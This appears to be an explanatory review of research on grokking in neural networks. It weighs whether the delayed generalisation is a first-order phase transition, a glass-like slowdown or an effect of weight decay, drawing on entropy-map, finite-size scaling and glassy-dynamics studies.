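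Rubin and colleagues tested this on networks with 150 inputs, 700 hidden units and 3,000 training examples. With v = 8/700², u reaches 30.2 when the noise level σ² falls to 0.18. The simulated networks began to learn the cubic part at about that noise level, and the change was sharper in larger versions. An infinitely wide network would need about half a million examples to learn it.

Specialised and unspecialised units coexist over a range of u, because the remaining error drives units to specialise and each one that does so reduces that error. Rubin and colleagues compare this to vapour under compression, where each droplet that forms relieves the pressure on the rest. At higher u, every unit specialises.

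This is good evidence for a first-order transition in the hidden units, but the theory does not include the delay. It replaces the training examples with a continuous distribution, which removes the difference between training and test data. A second model, for modular addition, trains on every possible sum, so it has no test set.

The evidence on timing comes from a separate experiment with 600 training examples and 50 networks at each of three widths. In the narrowest networks, with 700 hidden units, the test loss dropped sharply after a long plateau, and Φ had the extra minima that the theory predicts. The transition and the delay therefore occur together in these networks. But Rubin and colleagues did not measure how long a unit takes to cross between minima, so the barrier may not cause the delay.

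### An entropy map without a dip

Zhang and colleagues looked directly for a barrier by using Wang–Landau sampling to map entropy against training loss and test accuracy for three rules, all modulo 67.

| Rule | Ordinary training | Highest-entropy networks at low training loss |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | Generalises after a delay | Generalise well |
| x² + y | Generalises after a longer delay | Generalise less well than for x + y |
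| x³ + xy² + y | Never generalises | Do not generalise |

For the first two rules, ordinary training follows an L-shaped path on the map, first reaching low training loss at low test accuracy and then climbing to high test accuracy at nearly constant loss. Zhang and colleagues found no dip in entropy along the climb. They also found that the equilibrium curve, which gives the test accuracy with the highest entropy at each training loss, is continuous at low loss. They conclude that grokking is not a first-order transition.

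The gap between the training curve and the equilibrium curve was much larger than in the tasks without grokking that Yang and colleagues studied. Zhang and colleagues suggest that generalising networks fill more volume because they use only a few of their neurons for the rule, which leaves the other weights free to vary.

The third rule, x³ + xy² + y, is a useful control because its equilibrium networks fail to generalise. This shows that the sampler does not always make equilibrium look accurate, even though it uses the test examples to steer. Some settings on the map reach about 20% test accuracy, or roughly 450 correct answers where guessing would give 34, but they are too rare to matter in a fair draw. If the map is right, even unlimited exploration at these losses would not produce generalisation on this task.

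### Why a continuous curve leaves the question open

Whether a first-order transition looks abrupt depends on what one controls. When one raises the temperature of ice past 0 °C, the liquid fraction jumps from zero to one, but when one controls the heat added instead, the fraction rises steadily. Melting a kilogram of ice at 0 °C takes about 334 kJ, so half that heat melts half the ice.

Zhang and colleagues' equilibrium curve fixes the training loss, which acts as the energy, whereas Rubin and colleagues fix the noise strength, which acts as a temperature, and let the loss vary. Zhang's curve could therefore be continuous even if there is a first-order transition in temperature, provided that a network can be partly in each phase. Rubin's networks can be, because some of their hidden units specialise before others.

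One could look for such a transition in the total entropy at each loss, S(L). The Boltzmann distribution can have two peaks in the loss only if S(L) curves upwards over some range, which can be checked from an entropy map.

A barrier can also lie along a variable the map leaves out. Suppose that at a test accuracy of 50%, networks with unspecialised units and networks with specialised units each have an entropy of 1,000, while networks halfway between them have an entropy of 950. The map combines all three groups into a single entropy of about 1,000.7, so it shows no dip. But to change from one kind to the other, a network has to pass through a region 5 × 10²¹ times smaller than either group. Wang–Landau sampling would not help it cross, because the method weights networks only by their loss and accuracy.

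*How to explain grokking* (2024) describes a network that wanders among settings with zero training loss, from narrow ravines through a bottleneck to a wide valley where it generalises. The waiting time depends exponentially on the free-energy difference between the starting region and the bottleneck. If each extra training example removes a fixed amount of entropy from the starting region, the waiting time falls exponentially with the size of the training set, as experiments have found. This agreement supports the formula, but other mechanisms could also make learning faster with more data.

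Zhang and colleagues suggest that their results differ from Rubin's because the networks and data differ. Their transformer uses cross-entropy loss and ordinary weight decay, while Rubin's networks use squared-error loss and Langevin noise, so a transition in one model need not occur in the other. Similarly, Huang and Deng say that the change from fixed to learned features is sharp in some models and may be gradual in others.

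### Changing the size of the task

Averages in a finite system never change discontinuously, so physicists test for a phase transition by checking whether the change becomes sharper in larger systems. In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied this test to two-layer transformers learning addition modulo p, with p between 53 and 397. They trained 50 networks for each combination of p and training fraction, the share of all sums in the training set.

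They argue that test accuracy is a poor order parameter because it describes only the network's output. They instead measured how hidden activations varied across held-out sums, and took the logarithm of the ratio of the variation along the five strongest directions to the variation along all the others. This ratio rises when a few patterns come to dominate the network's representation.

The ratio changed at a training fraction of about 0.4 for all sizes, and the change became more abrupt as p grew. The differences between runs at the boundary also grew with p, and a power law fitted this growth much better than a curve that levels off, by 16.8 on AIC, a score for comparing fits. Bi and colleagues take this as strong evidence against a smooth crossover, but they tested only one simple curve that levels off.

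Bi and colleagues could not determine whether the transition is first-order. One statistic became negative in the two largest tasks, as it often does near a first-order transition. But a first-order transition should also split the runs near the boundary into two groups, and they found only one. They think a transition describes their data more naturally than a general slowdown does.

The training budget weakens that last conclusion. Every run had at most 40,000 steps of 512 examples, which allows about 18,000 passes through the training set when p = 53 and the training fraction is 0.4, but only about 309 when p = 397 and the fraction is 0.42. Some of the large networks that did not generalise may have needed more time. The experiment also varies the amount of data, so it shows the networks' final state but does not explain what causes the delay.

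### What moves the network during the delay

A barrier can delay learning. In *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, deep linear networks that started in a temporarily stable state took about 5,500 epochs (passes through the training data) to escape it, while those with random starting weights converged in about 10. The escape times followed the exponential law described earlier (R² = 0.991), as expected if batch noise drives the escape.

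In another run, with only 25 training examples, the test error stayed well above the training error for about 1,500 epochs before both fell. This looks like grokking, but the linear network could not memorise its noisy training data, and the delay lasted until it learned a second feature. The researchers deliberately placed these networks in the trap, so the experiments do not show that ordinary training falls into one.

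Batch noise cannot explain the delay in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, because their networks grokked with AdamW while training on the full training set at every step. Large steps can still disturb the weights, but the training has no equivalent of a steady supply of heat. This is also a problem for the glass explanation, because a glass needs heat to relax.

Weight decay is a plausible alternative explanation for the delay. At the learning rate of 0.003 and decay of 1 that Zhang and colleagues used for modular addition, a weight with no gradient halves every 231 steps, or almost nine times in 2,000 steps. A network that already fits its training data could therefore keep changing under weight decay until it generalises, without crossing a barrier or being a glass.

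Ziming Liu and colleagues had earlier attributed grokking to the weight norm, which in their view has to shrink into a suitable range before the network generalises. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of the norm by fixing it at 30 in transformers of three widths. Grokking almost disappeared, and the training curve ran just below the equilibrium curve. They compare this to a liquid that cools slowly enough to stay in equilibrium. But their sampler could not reach the memorising settings at this norm, so the network may have had none to get stuck in. If so, a barrier between memorising and generalising would also have no effect.

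### A slower way to cool

Zhang and colleagues also turned their sampler into an optimiser, WanD. Like the molecular-dynamics sampler, it moves the weights with friction, random kicks and a bias towards low loss. But it estimates entropy as a function of training loss alone, because test data must not be used in training.

On modular addition, WanD generalised within about 2,000 steps, roughly as fast as AdamW, but its test accuracy rose soon after its training accuracy. If both optimisers generalise at about the same time, WanD must fit the training data later. It therefore removes grokking by slowing memorisation, much as slow cooling prevents a glass from forming, rather than by speeding up generalisation.

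The weight norm kept rising during the WanD run and ended near 175. This is a clear counterexample to the claim that a network must have a small norm to generalise, although weight decay may still cause generalisation under AdamW. The result is weaker evidence on whether the network behaves like a glass, since random kicks would also help it cross a barrier. WanD is at an early stage, and its success depends on many settings.

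### Which signs of a glass researchers have found

In their comparison with a glass, Zhang and colleagues liken the generalising network to a more stable arrangement of molecules, and in places to a crystal. But crystallisation is itself a first-order transition, usually with a barrier to forming the first small crystals. A glass can also relax towards the equilibrium liquid without crystallising, which fits their map better. In a later conference abstract, they write that fast cooling traps networks in minima that do not generalise, which again suggests a barrier.

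Researchers were directly comparing training with glasses before the work on grokking. In *Comparing Dynamics*, Baity-Jesi and colleagues (2018) trained networks for different waiting times, then measured how far the weights moved. While the loss was falling, the networks aged, meaning that their weights moved more slowly after a longer wait. Once the loss was close to zero, ageing stopped and the weights diffused along the bottom of the landscape.

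Even a network with 10,000 units in one hidden layer aged, although theory suggests that such a wide network has no barriers. Baity-Jesi and colleagues attribute the slowdown to a growing number of flat directions. Some standard models of glasses slow down for the same reason, without crossing barriers, so the absence of a barrier on Zhang's map doesn't rule out a glass. When Baity-Jesi and colleagues cut the hidden layer to 10 units, the loss stayed well above zero and the weights moved much like the particles of a typical glass.

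Kerr Winter and Janssen (2024), in *Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks*, made a more detailed comparison, using about 10,000 networks. Their networks had six hidden layers and learned to tell even digits from odd ones. To measure movement, they replaced SGD with Langevin dynamics at a fixed temperature, because SGD's noise is too unlike thermal noise. They compared overparameterised networks, networks too small to fit the data, and small networks with a penalty on large weights.

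| Sign of a glass | Baity-Jesi and colleagues | Kerr Winter and Janssen |
|---|---|---|
| Ageing | Present while the loss falls, then stops | Present at low temperature in small networks, with or without the penalty; absent in overparameterised ones |
| Caging | Absent in large networks; possible in the network with 10 hidden units | Absent |
| Relaxation time that diverges above zero temperature | Not measured | Absent |
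| Separate groups of mobile and immobile weights | Not measured | Present at low temperature |

The missing divergence in the relaxation time is the strongest evidence against a glass, because Kerr Winter and Janssen regard such a divergence as the defining property of glasses. In the small networks, the relaxation time stopped growing below a certain temperature, where the slope of the loss moved the weights more than the noise did. In the overparameterised networks, it grew in proportion to 1/T, as it would for weights that diffuse freely on a flat surface.

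They also found that the share of weights still close to their earlier values fell roughly as t^(−0.48), close to the exponent of −0.5 in a simplified theory of glasses. But freely diffusing weights also give an exponent of −0.5, because their typical distance from the starting point grows as √t, so the share within any fixed small distance falls as 1/√t. The power law is therefore weak evidence that the network behaves like a glass.

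None of these networks closely resembles one that groks. Zhang and colleagues' transformer is heavily overparameterised, with about 215,000 weights, or 96 per training example. Kerr Winter and Janssen's overparameterised networks never aged, but they had no weight penalty. A penalty removes the flat regions at zero loss. The networks they measured with a penalty had only about 0.08 weights per training example.

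Zhang and colleagues leave looking for these signs in grokking networks to later work. One could start by measuring how far the weights move from several starting points during the delay, before test accuracy begins to rise. If the network is a glass, its weights should move more slowly from the later points. If noise has to carry the network over a single barrier, the starting point should make no difference, and the standard deviation of the delay across runs should be about equal to its mean.
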